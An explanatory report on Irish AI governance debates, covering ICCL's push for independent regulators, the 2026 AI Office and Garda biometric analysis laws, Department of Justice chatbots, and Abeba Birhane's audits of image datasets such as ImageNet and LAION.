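# Irish civil society, researchers and PauseAI Ireland in the AI debate

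## Ireland as a technology regulator, and the campaign for independent enforcement

Many of the largest US technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, have their European headquarters in Ireland, a country of a little over five million people. Under EU law, Irish public bodies therefore do much of the work of overseeing those companies for the whole Union. Several groups in Ireland criticise how the State does this work, and how companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, campaigns for regulators that are independent of ministers and industry, and opposes facial recognition in policing. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, led by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, examines AI systems and the data behind them. PauseAI Ireland belongs to an international movement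 that wants a halt to the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe and under democratic control. The dispute over enforcement is the oldest of these groups' concerns and began with privacy law.

### How a case reaches Dublin

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. A company that handles personal data in several member states answers chiefly to one regulator, the "lead supervisory authority" of the country where it has its main establishment. For many big technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Regulators in other member states still take complaints from their own residents and can object to the DPC's draft decisions. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides by binding vote.

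On the day the GDPR took effect, the Vienna privacy group noyb complained on behalf of an Austrian Facebook user that the company had made people accept its use of their data or leave the service. The case passed to the DPC in Dublin, which circulated a draft decision in October 2021 that largely accepted Facebook's argument that its contract with users covered personalised advertising. Other regulators objected, and in December 2022 the Board overruled the DPC, which then fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €390 million over this complaint and a similar Belgian one about Instagram. The Board had also told the DPC to investigate Meta's handling of sensitive data more widely. The DPC challenged that instruction in the EU courts and lost in January 2025. ICCL welcomed the judgment as a rejection of the DPC's stance.

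Under the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, national market surveillance authorities each enforce, in their own country, the bans on some uses of AI and the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini, through its AI Office. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead-authority rule, so Irish regulators have less authority over an AI company headquartered in Dublin under the Act than under the GDPR. But when such a company trains a model on Europeans' personal data, the GDPR still applies and the DPC is the lead authority.

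### What ICCL means by independence

ICCL dates from the 1970s and campaigned for the legalisation of contraception, divorce and homosexuality before it took up technology. Its technology unit, Enforce, consists mainly of Johnny Ryan, who previously worked in the online advertising and browser business, and Kris Shrishak, a technologist who leads its work on the AI Act. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with ICCL*, the two describe combining technical study with litigation and lobbying, and say they have "little faith in self-regulation". Two other bodies often appear alongside ICCL. Digital Rights Ireland is a small campaign group whose lawsuit led the EU's top court to strike down the Union's data retention law in 2014. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is the state's official human rights institution and equality body. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, used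 to run ICCL, so the frequent agreement between the two is not entirely independent.

In ICCL's papers, taken together, a regulator is independent if ministries do not control it, it has its own money, its staff can analyse the systems they oversee, and its decision-makers have no ties to the firms they regulate. ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) began by claiming that Ireland was losing credibility through its "lethargic" enforcement of the GDPR. Shrishak, who signed it, asked for regulators with an adequate budget, technical experts on staff, and a pool of outside advisers with no real or perceived conflict of interest with the companies. In 2025 ICCL added that no government department should house the new AI office.

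The DPC does well on the first two counts, since statute makes it independent and parliament votes it a budget. RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government* reports that ICCL offered the DPC as the model for an AI office. That is awkward for the argument, because ICCL also calls the DPC lethargic. Legal independence is evidently not enough to produce the enforcement ICCL wants.

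The regulators' expertise in AI is disputed. The Irish Examiner reported in *Civil liberties groups caution against public bodies using AI* that Shrishak, in evidence prepared for parliament in October 2025, complained of a "huge dearth" of AI knowledge among the nine bodies with fundamental-rights powers under the AI Act, one of which is the DPC.

In autumn 2025 the government made Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, one of the DPC's three commissioners. That October, ICCL formally complained to the European Commission that the selection lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest. Under Irish law, the government appoints commissioners on the recommendation of the state's Public Appointments Service. This requirement protects against patronage more than against industry ties, which were ICCL's main worry.

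### The advertising cases and the DPC's record

ICCL's longest campaign concerns real-time bidding, the system that fills advertising space on websites and apps. When someone opens a page, software sends a description of that person, often including their location and the subject of the page, to many companies, which bid within a fraction of a second to show an advertisement. The losing bidders also receive the data. Ryan and Shrishak told the European AI Fund that the system exposes a European's data 376 times a day on average, and they call it the biggest data breach ever recorded.

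Ryan first complained to the DPC about Google's part in this in September 2018, before joining ICCL. The DPC opened an inquiry in May 2019. In 2022, with the inquiry still undecided, ICCL took the DPC to the High Court for failing to act. It has also litigated in Germany and California. Regulators elsewhere acted sooner. Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe, the industry body behind the consent pop-ups on many websites, €250,000 in 2022, and a Brussels court upheld the fine in 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Mobilewalla, a data broker that drew on bidding data, after a submission that ICCL led with two partner organisations, though the timing does not prove that the submission prompted the action.

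In May 2025 ICCL applied to the High Court to bring a collective action against Microsoft over its advertising exchange. It was the first attempt to use a 2023 Irish law that lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Such a case bypasses the regulator, which makes it attractive to an organisation that has spent years waiting for the regulator to act.

In September 2021 ICCL calculated that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases before the DPC were still unresolved. The DPC disputed this and later published its own figures, according to which it had concluded about two thirds of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority. Both figures can be correct, because ICCL counted large cases that call for a formal decision, while the DPC's total includes individual complaints, many of which end in a settlement between the user and the company.

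The DPC can also cite its fines, including €405 million against Instagram in 2022, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 and €530 million against TikTok in 2025. ICCL applauded the Instagram fine, which forced the company to fix a problem that had exposed children to risk for years. The Meta fine, the largest, is weaker evidence for the DPC because the regulator had proposed no fine until the European Board instructed it to impose one.

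The Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes its work on AI as mostly preventive. It announced on 25 September that it had dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including products from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, on matters such as the legal basis for training a model or the protection of children. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), the full study, distinguishes this supervision from formal inquiries. The supervision is voluntary, and companies bring their plans to the DPC before launch. The DPC can also use compulsion. In August 2024 it went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok model, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

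Supervision of this kind, unlike a fine, can change a product before anyone comes to harm. But it happens largely out of public view, and the count of 180 measures activity, not how many of the products eventually complied. In 2024, ICCL asked for regulators with an "investigative and sceptical" culture and warned against a soft touch. Whether the DPC's model is a soft touch depends on what companies do with its recommendations, and so far the public has to rely mainly on the DPC's own account of that.

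### The AI office: what ICCL asked for and what the Act provides

In October 2025 ICCL took its argument to the AI committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. A month earlier, the government had announced a national AI office and planned to place it inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which is also responsible for attracting technology investment. Shrishak asked for an office outside every department, with a commissioner, a dedicated budget and technical experts, as The Irish Times reported in *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025). ICCL's director, Joe O'Brien, asked for clarity on how the State decides to use AI and how it tells people about that use. The Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025) also records a request for a public register of every algorithmic system used by public bodies. Filings on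 the state's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, show that in September ICCL had already met the committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, two other members of parliament and, briefly, a senior official of the enterprise department.

The government published its outline of a law in February 2026 and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill in June. Parliament then moved quickly. The committee examining the outline had still not published its report on 23 June, the day before the first full debate in the Dáil (the lower house), according to the parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed the Bill into law on 21 July. No amendment had passed, and the law firm Matheson, in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), found it somewhat unusual that the text had not changed since publication.

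The Act creates Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland, as a legal body separate from the department, which formally meets ICCL's first request. The office coordinates but does not investigate or fine companies itself. Those powers lie with existing sectoral regulators, in a system of 15 national authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). In 2024, ICCL had proposed a more centralised arrangement, with one body such as the DPC handling banned systems and most high-risk ones. The sectoral regulators do have strong powers. They can demand a provider's training data and, under certain conditions, its source code, and refusal is a criminal offence. Independent adjudicators decide on fines, subject to the courts.

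How separate the office is in practice depends on the detail of the Oireachtas's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*. The office "shall be independent in the performance of its functions", but "subject to this Act", and the Act leaves the enterprise minister a good deal of control:

- The minister can direct the office in writing to comply with government policy on AI, and must lay the direction before parliament. Fines and adjudication are out of bounds, as are the office's coordination of other regulators, its support for their joint investigations and its provision of expertise. Work such as promoting AI innovation and informing the public is open to direction.
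- The minister appoints the seven board members. In future the Public Appointments Service must recommend them, but the first board was exempt from this. The minister also designated the first chief executive; there is no commissioner.
- The minister decides each year, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure, how much money to advance. The same two ministers must approve staff numbers and pay.
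- Board members must disclose a material interest in any matter before them and withdraw from the discussion. The chief executive needs consent to hold another job.

IHREC had objected to this design while it was still an outline. The Irish Legal News article *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law* reports that IHREC told a parliamentary committee that ministerial control of the office was inconsistent with the AI Act, which requires national authorities to work independently and without bias. The limits on directions answer part of the objection, because a minister cannot use directions to protect a particular company from a fine. But the minister still sets the office's income every year, so the office has no budget of its own in ICCL's sense, and it is hard to see how it could hire experts the minister did not wish to pay for.

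The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator. *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026) lists seven members, including two professors, a former senior civil servant as chair, and two people who hold senior AI posts in private companies. Another member, Michelle Kearney, was working in the enterprise department when she was appointed and had led the setting up of the office. Her knowledge of the office is an advantage, but having a serving official of the sponsoring department on the oversight board is close to the opposite of what ICCL had asked for.

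The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment expected the AI Office of Ireland to open on 2 August 2026. In *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), it promised further legislation in the autumn, partly to reflect EU amendments to the AI Act.

ICCL's request for disclosure fared worst. The Act sets up an "AI register", but it records banned practices, serious incidents and certain high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, not the AI that public bodies use. IHREC had pressed for a mandatory register of public bodies' AI, and parliament's AI committee had recommended a milder measure, annual public reports by every public body that uses AI in its services, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Under the AI Act, public bodies must enter most of their high-risk systems in an EU database,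 but this duty would not normally cover a chatbot that answers questions.

### The immigration chatbots

Chatbots are the best-documented case of the Irish State using AI on people with little power to object. The Department of Justice ran two on its websites, Tara for immigration and Erin for people seeking asylum, and a third AI tool for customer support. The Dublin Inquirer reported in *For "urgent" questions, the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers* that people who emailed the asylum office got an automatic reply suggesting Erin for urgent queries. Before chatting, users had to accept a disclaimer, written in English, that the department took no responsibility for the answers.

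ICCL obtained records under freedom of information law and told the AI committee in October 2025 that the department had run no tender for its three chatbots and had not tested them for bias or assessed their risks or environmental impact. The department had also refused to name the supplier of one of them, citing commercial sensitivity. According to the Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?*, the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, later named Ludex, a small Dublin company that had received €229,454 to support and maintain Erin and Tara. The chatbots grew out of a state scheme for early-stage prototypes, which partly explains the lack of a tender, but the agency behind the scheme told Shrishak that buying a finished product would have needed a full one. In November 2025 ICCL (2025) published an investigation which concluded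 that the chatbots misled people, and invited anyone who had suffered from a wrong answer to come forward.

The department defends the tools as low-risk. It told The Irish Times, for the article *AI technologies being used in effort to reduce risk of fraud*, that they play no part in decisions on applications and draw on material the department supplies. This classification is reasonable under the AI Act, whose high-risk rules for migration mainly cover systems that assess people or their claims. But TJ McIntyre, a privacy specialist at University College Dublin, said in the same article that the people affected are vulnerable and that many do not have English as a first language. A wrong answer about an asylum procedure can badly hurt someone who acts on it, even if the tool plays no part in deciding their application.

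The argument resumed in September 2026 over an assistant built on Microsoft's Copilot that helps applicants follow their cases and send in queries. ICCL repeated that its freedom of information requests had turned up no tender or risk assessment. O'Callaghan answered, in the Irish Examiner's *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*, that staff take over complex questions, that users are told when they are dealing with AI, and that the department had "appropriate governance, risk assessment and oversight structures". He described general arrangements without identifying a particular assessment, so he did not directly address ICCL's claim. ICCL again called for a public register, arguing that nobody outside government knows how many other such systems public bodies run.

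### The summit letters

IHREC had a similar, smaller difficulty getting fundamental rights onto the agenda of the International AI Summit in Dublin. The summit, on 14 October 2026, was a flagship event of Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, and campaigners for a pause in AI development protested against it. IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), of 17 April, asked the organisers to include human rights experts as speakers and panellists, and offered to suggest names. Two months later its director, Deirdre Malone, wrote in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026) that IHREC had received no reply, and that the preliminary programme mentioned trustworthy AI and governance but reflected no discussion of fundamental rights. IHREC is one of the nine bodies that Ireland has designated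 to protect those rights under the AI Act, and the department that had not replied is responsible for implementing the Act.

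## Police facial recognition and the dispute over "biometric analysis"

ICCL's other long campaign is about police use of facial recognition. In May 2022 the then justice minister, Helen McEntee, announced that she would let gardaí, the Irish police, use the technology. Dozens of academics and rights groups opposed the plan in an open letter the next month. Parliament left the power out of its 2023 law on police recording devices, and the government published the outline of a separate measure that December. The Oireachtas justice committee held a hearing on it in February 2024. A full Bill followed in December 2025, the Dáil passed it in May 2026, and it became law in July. It permits gardaí to carry out "biometric analysis", a term that does not appear in the AI Act and that critics say is another name for facial recognition.

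### How a search works and how it fails

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares that template with others and gives each pair a similarity score. Faces that score above a set threshold go onto a list of candidates, which a person should then check. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to miss a correct match but adds more incorrect ones to the list.

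Verification compares a face with a single photograph, as when a passport gate confirms that a traveller is the passport's owner. Identification compares one face with many stored faces, called the reference database, to find out who someone is. Police can do this live, as people walk past a camera, or retrospectively, on recorded footage.

The number of wrong candidates grows with the number of faces searched. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons, police looking for one face among a million should expect about 100 wrong candidates. Even if the software also finds the right person, that person will be one of about 101 candidates. In a search of 2,000 faces from a single investigation, the same software would produce a wrong candidate roughly one time in five.

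Opponents of the plan in 2022 often quoted an error rate of about 80 per cent. It comes from a 2019 study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six live trials by London's Metropolitan Police. Of the 42 matches they assessed, they could confirm only eight as correct. The other 34 included proven mistakes and matches that nobody managed to verify. The figure is a share of alerts, not of faces scanned. If very few wanted people walk past a camera, most alerts will be false even when the software rarely errs. A retrospective search has a different mix of faces, and an examiner has time to compare them, so the London figure does not predict its error rate. Grainy CCTV could still make a retrospective search less accurate than a live one with a well-placed camera.

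Facial recognition software has improved a great deal since then. The best algorithms now miss the right person in well under one per cent of searches in tests by the US standards institute NIST, which use good police photographs and databases of millions. Bias depends heavily on the product and the threshold set for a match. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software British police use for retrospective searches. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false candidate for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The figure was 9.9 per cent for Black women. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then lowered it again when forces complained that the share of searches yielding a possible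 match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent. The government said it had bought a less biased replacement.

### The case against, and the replies

The fullest Irish argument against the plan is ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland's *Submission to the Joint Oireachtas Committee on Justice* (2024), which addressed the 2023 outline. After its hearing, the committee made 32 recommendations. McLaughlin's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, gives the justice department's responses. By then the government had rewritten the measure, partly in response to the criticism.

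The two groups first challenged the legal basis. EU law requires such a power to be clear, precise and foreseeable, but the outline let gardaí follow a person's movements to "progress an investigation" without defining the phrase. The groups warned that vague law puts convictions at risk, and cited Graham Dwyer, a murderer who won a 2022 ruling from the EU's top court against the Irish rules under which gardaí had obtained his phone data. The department replied that the new Bill was as robust as possible. Dwyer's case supports the groups' warning less than they suggest, because the Irish Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2024.

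The groups relied on an EU directive that lets police process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". They took this to mean as a last resort, and wanted a judge or another independent authority to approve each search. The government's main argument is speed. Jim O'Callaghan, McEntee's successor, said that time matters in serious investigations and that gardaí should not have to trawl through thousands of hours of footage by hand, according to Biometric Update's *Irish government backs bill on police use of biometric recognition* (2025). Saving time is a good reason to want the software, but it does not show that each search is strictly necessary. The enacted law requires only that a search be "necessary and proportionate", and drops even the outline's requirement for written approval from a chief superintendent. The department pointed out that general data protection law continues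 to apply.

The groups had more success on databases. The outline would have let gardaí compare faces with any biometric data they legally held, and it did not say where that data would come from. The groups pointed out that the State had already built a database of 3.2 million people's faces for its public services card. The DPC later fined the welfare department over this database. Garda Commissioner Drew Harris told the committee, "It is not our intention to run images against a database." The government then removed reference databases from the Bill. It plans to bring them back in a second Bill, which would permit both retrospective and live identification. It argues that Prüm II, an EU regulation on police cooperation, obliges Ireland to set up a database of facial images.

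The groups argued that women and people of colour are more likely to be falsely matched, and so wrongly accused. Abeba Birhane gave the committee similar evidence, describing the technology as flawed and discriminatory. The submission also cited a study of hers in which computer vision models labelled Black people "criminal" more often than other people. That study concerns how models classify people, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether two photographs show the same face. The department answered that the software would serve only as "decision support" and that trained staff would assess its results. Human review can catch errors, but an examiner who knows the case may see the match they hope for. The groups had therefore wanted someone with no knowledge of the investigation to do the search. The committee had recommended an annual independent audit with accuracy figures by race and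 sex, but the department offered an annual review by a judge instead.

Lastly, the groups objected that retrospective searching lets gardaí "press 'rewind'" on someone's life, and that people who know this may stay away from demonstrations or places of worship. Recorded footage can reveal more than a live camera because there is much more of it. The department replied that gardaí may search only for suspects in serious crimes, threats to state security, victims and missing people. But to find a suspect in a crowd, the software has to process everyone else's face too. The Act contains no special rule for protests, though its code of practice must set limits of time and place.

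### What the Act permits

The Oireachtas's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* defines biometric analysis as automated "recognition and categorising" of people's physical or behavioural features in material from an investigation. Gardaí can sort people in footage by their features, find every appearance of someone whose name they do not know, or look for someone they have already identified. The Bill allowed the last of these only "for the purpose of localising" the person. The Act changed this to "including for the purpose of localising", so locating the person is now just one example of a permitted aim. Róisín Costello, who teaches law at Trinity College Dublin, and Olga Cronin, who works for ICCL, had objected in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights* that the Bill did not define "localising", which might cover following someone over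 a long period.

When gardaí act alone, they may use the power for three purposes: dealing with "arrestable offences", protecting the security of the State, and finding missing people. An arrestable offence is one with a maximum sentence of five years or more. This includes shoplifting, because theft carries a maximum of ten years.

The main safeguards vary in strength:

- Searches must be retrospective, but the Act sets no minimum delay. The committee had asked for one, to prevent "live-like" tracking with footage a few minutes old.
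- Gardaí may search only material they obtained in the course of the relevant investigation. This rules out a general search of state photographs.
- A member of Garda personnel must review the results and find them reliable enough to use. The reviewer can belong to the investigating team, and the Act has no test of reliability.
- If gardaí comply with the Act and any applicable code of practice, the law presumes that the search was necessary and proportionate. The two groups had objected to this presumption in the outline.
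- The Garda Commissioner must keep a written list of searches and draft the code, after a human rights assessment and consultation with the public, the DPC and IHREC. Both houses of parliament must approve it.
- Anyone who knowingly falsifies or conceals the results faces up to five years in prison.

A High Court judge must also review how gardaí use the power and report to the Taoiseach (the prime minister) at least once a year, including on human rights. The judge can inspect records but does not approve individual searches. McLaughlin recalled criticism of a similar arrangement for phone data, in which a busy judge with no staff or technical advisers had to rely on the bodies under review. The judge's review is probably the Act's most important outside check, but it takes place after the search, when the person concerned may already have been harmed.

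### The late amendment

The text the Dáil passed on 13 May had only those three purposes. Shortly before the summer recess, the government added a fourth in the Seanad (the upper house): cooperation with "other law enforcement agencies" on "criminal offences", with no minimum sentence required. The Act defines such an agency as a police force or similar authority anywhere outside the State. The amended Bill returned to the Dáil's agenda on 8 July, according to *Dáil Me In!* (pathwaypr, 2026), a public relations firm's guide to the week in parliament.

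For example, insulting behaviour in a public place that is likely to cause a breach of the peace carries a maximum of three months in prison in Ireland. If a man shouts insults at a rally in Dublin, gardaí cannot use biometric analysis to find him in CCTV footage for their own investigation, but they may be able to if he does the same in Belfast and the Northern Irish police ask for help.

| | Gardaí acting alone | Gardaí cooperating with a foreign force |
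|---|---|---|
| Minimum seriousness | Maximum sentence of five years or more | None |
| Search for the man who shouted insults | Not permitted | Permitted, if necessary and proportionate |
| Approval before the search | None | None |
| Review of results by Garda personnel | Required | Required |

The second route has some limits. Gardaí must still have obtained the footage in the course of "the relevant investigation", and it is unclear whether footage that a foreign force sends them would always qualify. They would also have to justify searching for someone over a few insults, though the presumption of proportionality would help them. But the Act does not require the conduct to be a crime in Ireland, or the offence to have happened abroad. The change was also not needed to preserve existing arrangements, because the Bill already left intact the laws under which gardaí exchange data with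 Europol and foreign forces.

### Does the Act evade the AI Act?

*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026), an article in the Dublin solicitor Simon McGarr's newsletter *The Gist*, makes the strongest accusation, that a police force elsewhere in the EU could avoid its own duty to seek a judge's approval by sending footage to Ireland for "analysis". Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police who use a high-risk AI system for a targeted retrospective search for a suspect must seek approval beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt, so even full compliance would not put every search before a judge.

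The accusation depends partly on whether biometric analysis counts as biometric identification. The Irish Act defines identification as comparison with a database of "one or more named individuals" and excludes it from analysis. The AI Act also refers to a database, but does not require names in it. The government says that analysis finds instances of a person without seeking to identify them, according to Irish Legal News' *Garda biometric analysis bill published* (2025). This distinction has some merit, since two matching images of a stranger do not reveal the stranger's name. But O'Callaghan undermined it in the Seanad when he described analysis as "trying to identify unidentified individuals", a remark quoted in The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*. The distinction is weakest when gardaí already know whom they are looking for, because each match then attaches a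 known name to a face in the footage, which is hard to tell apart from identification. Costello and Cronin add that draft guidelines from the European Commission support the broader reading. O'Callaghan told senators that the Irish distinction would hold "irrespective of what the AI Act says", but an Irish statute cannot change the meaning of an EU regulation.

Ireland has a partial exemption from Article 26(10), which neither article in The Gist mentions. Under Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, Ireland stays out of EU measures on policing and criminal justice unless it opts in. Recital 40 of the AI Act applies this to Article 26(10), to the restrictions on live police identification, and to parts of the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The exemption covers police and criminal justice work only where Ireland is not bound by EU cooperation rules that require compliance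 with those provisions. In an ordinary Irish investigation, gardaí would probably not need a judge's approval under Article 26(10) even if the Act explicitly called the technique identification. Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage* also notes that some of the policing rules do not bind Ireland automatically.

The exemption weakens the claim that the government invented a term to avoid judicial approval at home. It makes the cooperation route more important, because the exemption may not cover a search under an EU cooperation measure that Ireland has joined. Article 26(10) could then apply, and whether gardaí needed approval would depend on whether "analysis" counts as identification. McGarr's loophole is therefore plausible, but it is a prediction about how police forces might behave, and the courts of the requesting country might refuse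 the evidence.

Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports that O'Callaghan, the minister, also replied to Senator Alice-Mary Higgins's accusation that the government was sidestepping the AI Act. He said the regulation applies directly in Ireland. Most of it does, including the duties on suppliers of high-risk systems to test for accuracy and bias. But Ireland is largely exempt from the rules on judicial approval, so his reply does not fully answer the accusation on that point. The directly applicable rules also create a difficulty for the Irish safeguards, because the AI Act normally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, unless national or EU law treats this as disproportionate for the police. The Irish Act requires one reviewer and does not address the second. McLaughlin warned before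 the amendment that the new term left it unclear which of these duties would apply.

### Commencement and possible challenges

The President signed the Bill on 16 July 2026, according to the President of Ireland's *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2026). She could have asked the Supreme Court to rule on whether it was constitutional but did not, so anyone affected can still challenge it on that ground.

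After her signature, the justice minister must still bring the new powers into force by order, and can start different sections on different days. Such orders can take years. On 24 June 2026, two and a half years after parliament passed the 2023 law, its sections on number plate recognition and live CCTV feeds were still waiting for one (Irish Statute Book, 2026). It is not clear whether the minister has since brought the 2026 Act into force, or whether anyone has challenged it in court.

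## Auditing AI at Trinity College Dublin, and the ADAPT and CeADAR research centres

Abeba Birhane, who gave the justice committee evidence against police facial recognition, became known for her dataset audits. In these audits, outsiders systematically examine the data behind an AI model to measure what the data contain and what harm they may cause. Birhane grew up in Ethiopia and began this work as a doctoral student at University College Dublin. She later advised the Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, and sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In November 2024 she launched the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin.

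An audit examines what went into a model, while an evaluation tests its outputs. An evaluator might show a model photographs of faces and count its mistakes, which can show that the model is biased but not why. A company's own documentation covers only what the company chooses to disclose. In 2021 OpenAI published a paper on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. OpenAI disclosed that CLIP had given offensive labels to about 14 per cent of Black people's faces in one test, but it never released the 400 million pairs of images and texts used to train the model.

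*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a review by Birhane and others, who argued that, besides measuring a system, auditors should say why they are examining it and what they want to achieve. They also warned of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use an audit to look accountable without changing anything.

### How a dataset audit works

A full audit has six steps, though few audits include all of them:

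1. Obtain the data, or a sample large enough to represent them.
2. Choose the harms to look for, such as slurs, pornography or photographs taken without consent.
3. Classify the material. Nobody can read billions of captions, so auditors use software or search for particular words.
4. Check some of the results by hand.
5. Repeat the measurement on a larger or smaller version of the dataset.
6. Test models that developers trained on each version, to see whether differences in the data reappear in the models.

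### From ImageNet to LAION

Birhane's first large audit was of ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, studied its best-known part, about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Face-detection programs counted between 101,000 and 132,000 people, none of whom had agreed to appear. Another program scored the pictures for sexual content and flagged five categories, including "bikini" and "miniskirt". The auditors then went through pictures by hand and listed 62 that were pornographic or voyeuristic, including some taken up women's skirts.

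The 62 pictures are a tiny share of the 1.2 million, though the search was too narrow to give a total. The share also matters little to the women in the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane easily identified some of them with commercial face-search engines, including teachers and medical professionals.

The same paper had a bigger effect on another dataset, Tiny Images, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built from 79 million pictures. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, and included racist and misogynistic slurs. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, nobody had audited the dataset before. When the press reported the findings in 2020, the dataset's creators withdrew it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that there were too many pictures, each only 32 pixels square, for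 people to check by eye. The withdrawal is the clearest result of any of Birhane's audits, but researchers kept using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets drawn from Tiny Images.

The next audits concerned LAION, a German non-profit that published open datasets so that researchers outside the big companies could build models like OpenAI's. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists the web addresses of 414 million images, each with its "alt text", the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. LAION used CLIP to discard pairs whose text and image did not match.

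In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into LAION's search page. Words such as "Latina" and "aunty" brought up pornography, and some results showed rape. The search tool might have over-represented such pictures, so they also searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 captions that contained "desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34 per cent also had, in the caption or web address, a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "hot". The figure was 28 per cent for "Latina" and 16 per cent for "nun". The method was crude and would count, for example, a caption for an adult-sized nun costume. LAION's own safety labels also look unreliable, because they marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" entries as unsafe.

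### Does more data make the problem worse?

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rest of a very large dataset would outweigh its bad material, as developers often assumed. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion pairs that form the English part of LAION-5B. They later developed the work into two papers, one on the data and one on the models.

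For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A program called pysentimiento scored each caption separately for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and the researchers counted a caption if any score was above 0.5. The rate rose from 298 captions per 100,000 in the smaller dataset to 344 in the larger, an increase of 15 per cent, or about 12 per cent by the researchers' preferred, more cautious calculation, which allows for sampling error. The estimated number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mostly because the larger dataset is more than five times the size of the smaller.

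Size may not have caused the higher rate. LAION had also loosened its filter, lowering the minimum CLIP matching score for pairs from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and her co-authors mentioned this as a possible explanation, and their comparison cannot separate it from the effect of size.

The second paper, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 models on 597 studio portraits of people who had consented and stated their own race and sex. Each model matched every face to one of eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of men whom two of the model types labelled "criminal".

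| Men in the portraits | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion pairs | Larger model, 400 million pairs | Larger model, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99 | 80 | 12 | 77 |
| Latino | 98 | 51 | 2 | 71 |
| White | 89 | 33 | 8 | 61 |
| Asian | 89 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

Larger training datasets made the larger model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced this finding without limiting it to that model. With more data, the smaller model classified people in every group as criminals less often. The rate fell much less for Black men, so the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 percentage points to 46.

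The result for the larger model depends on just three of the 14 models: two snapshots from the same training run on the smaller dataset, and one model trained on the larger. The researchers wrote that changing the labels or the type of model could easily reverse the results. The labels they chose also included only one harmless answer. So the figures show that the models associate some faces with crime more than others, but not how often a real product would call someone a criminal.

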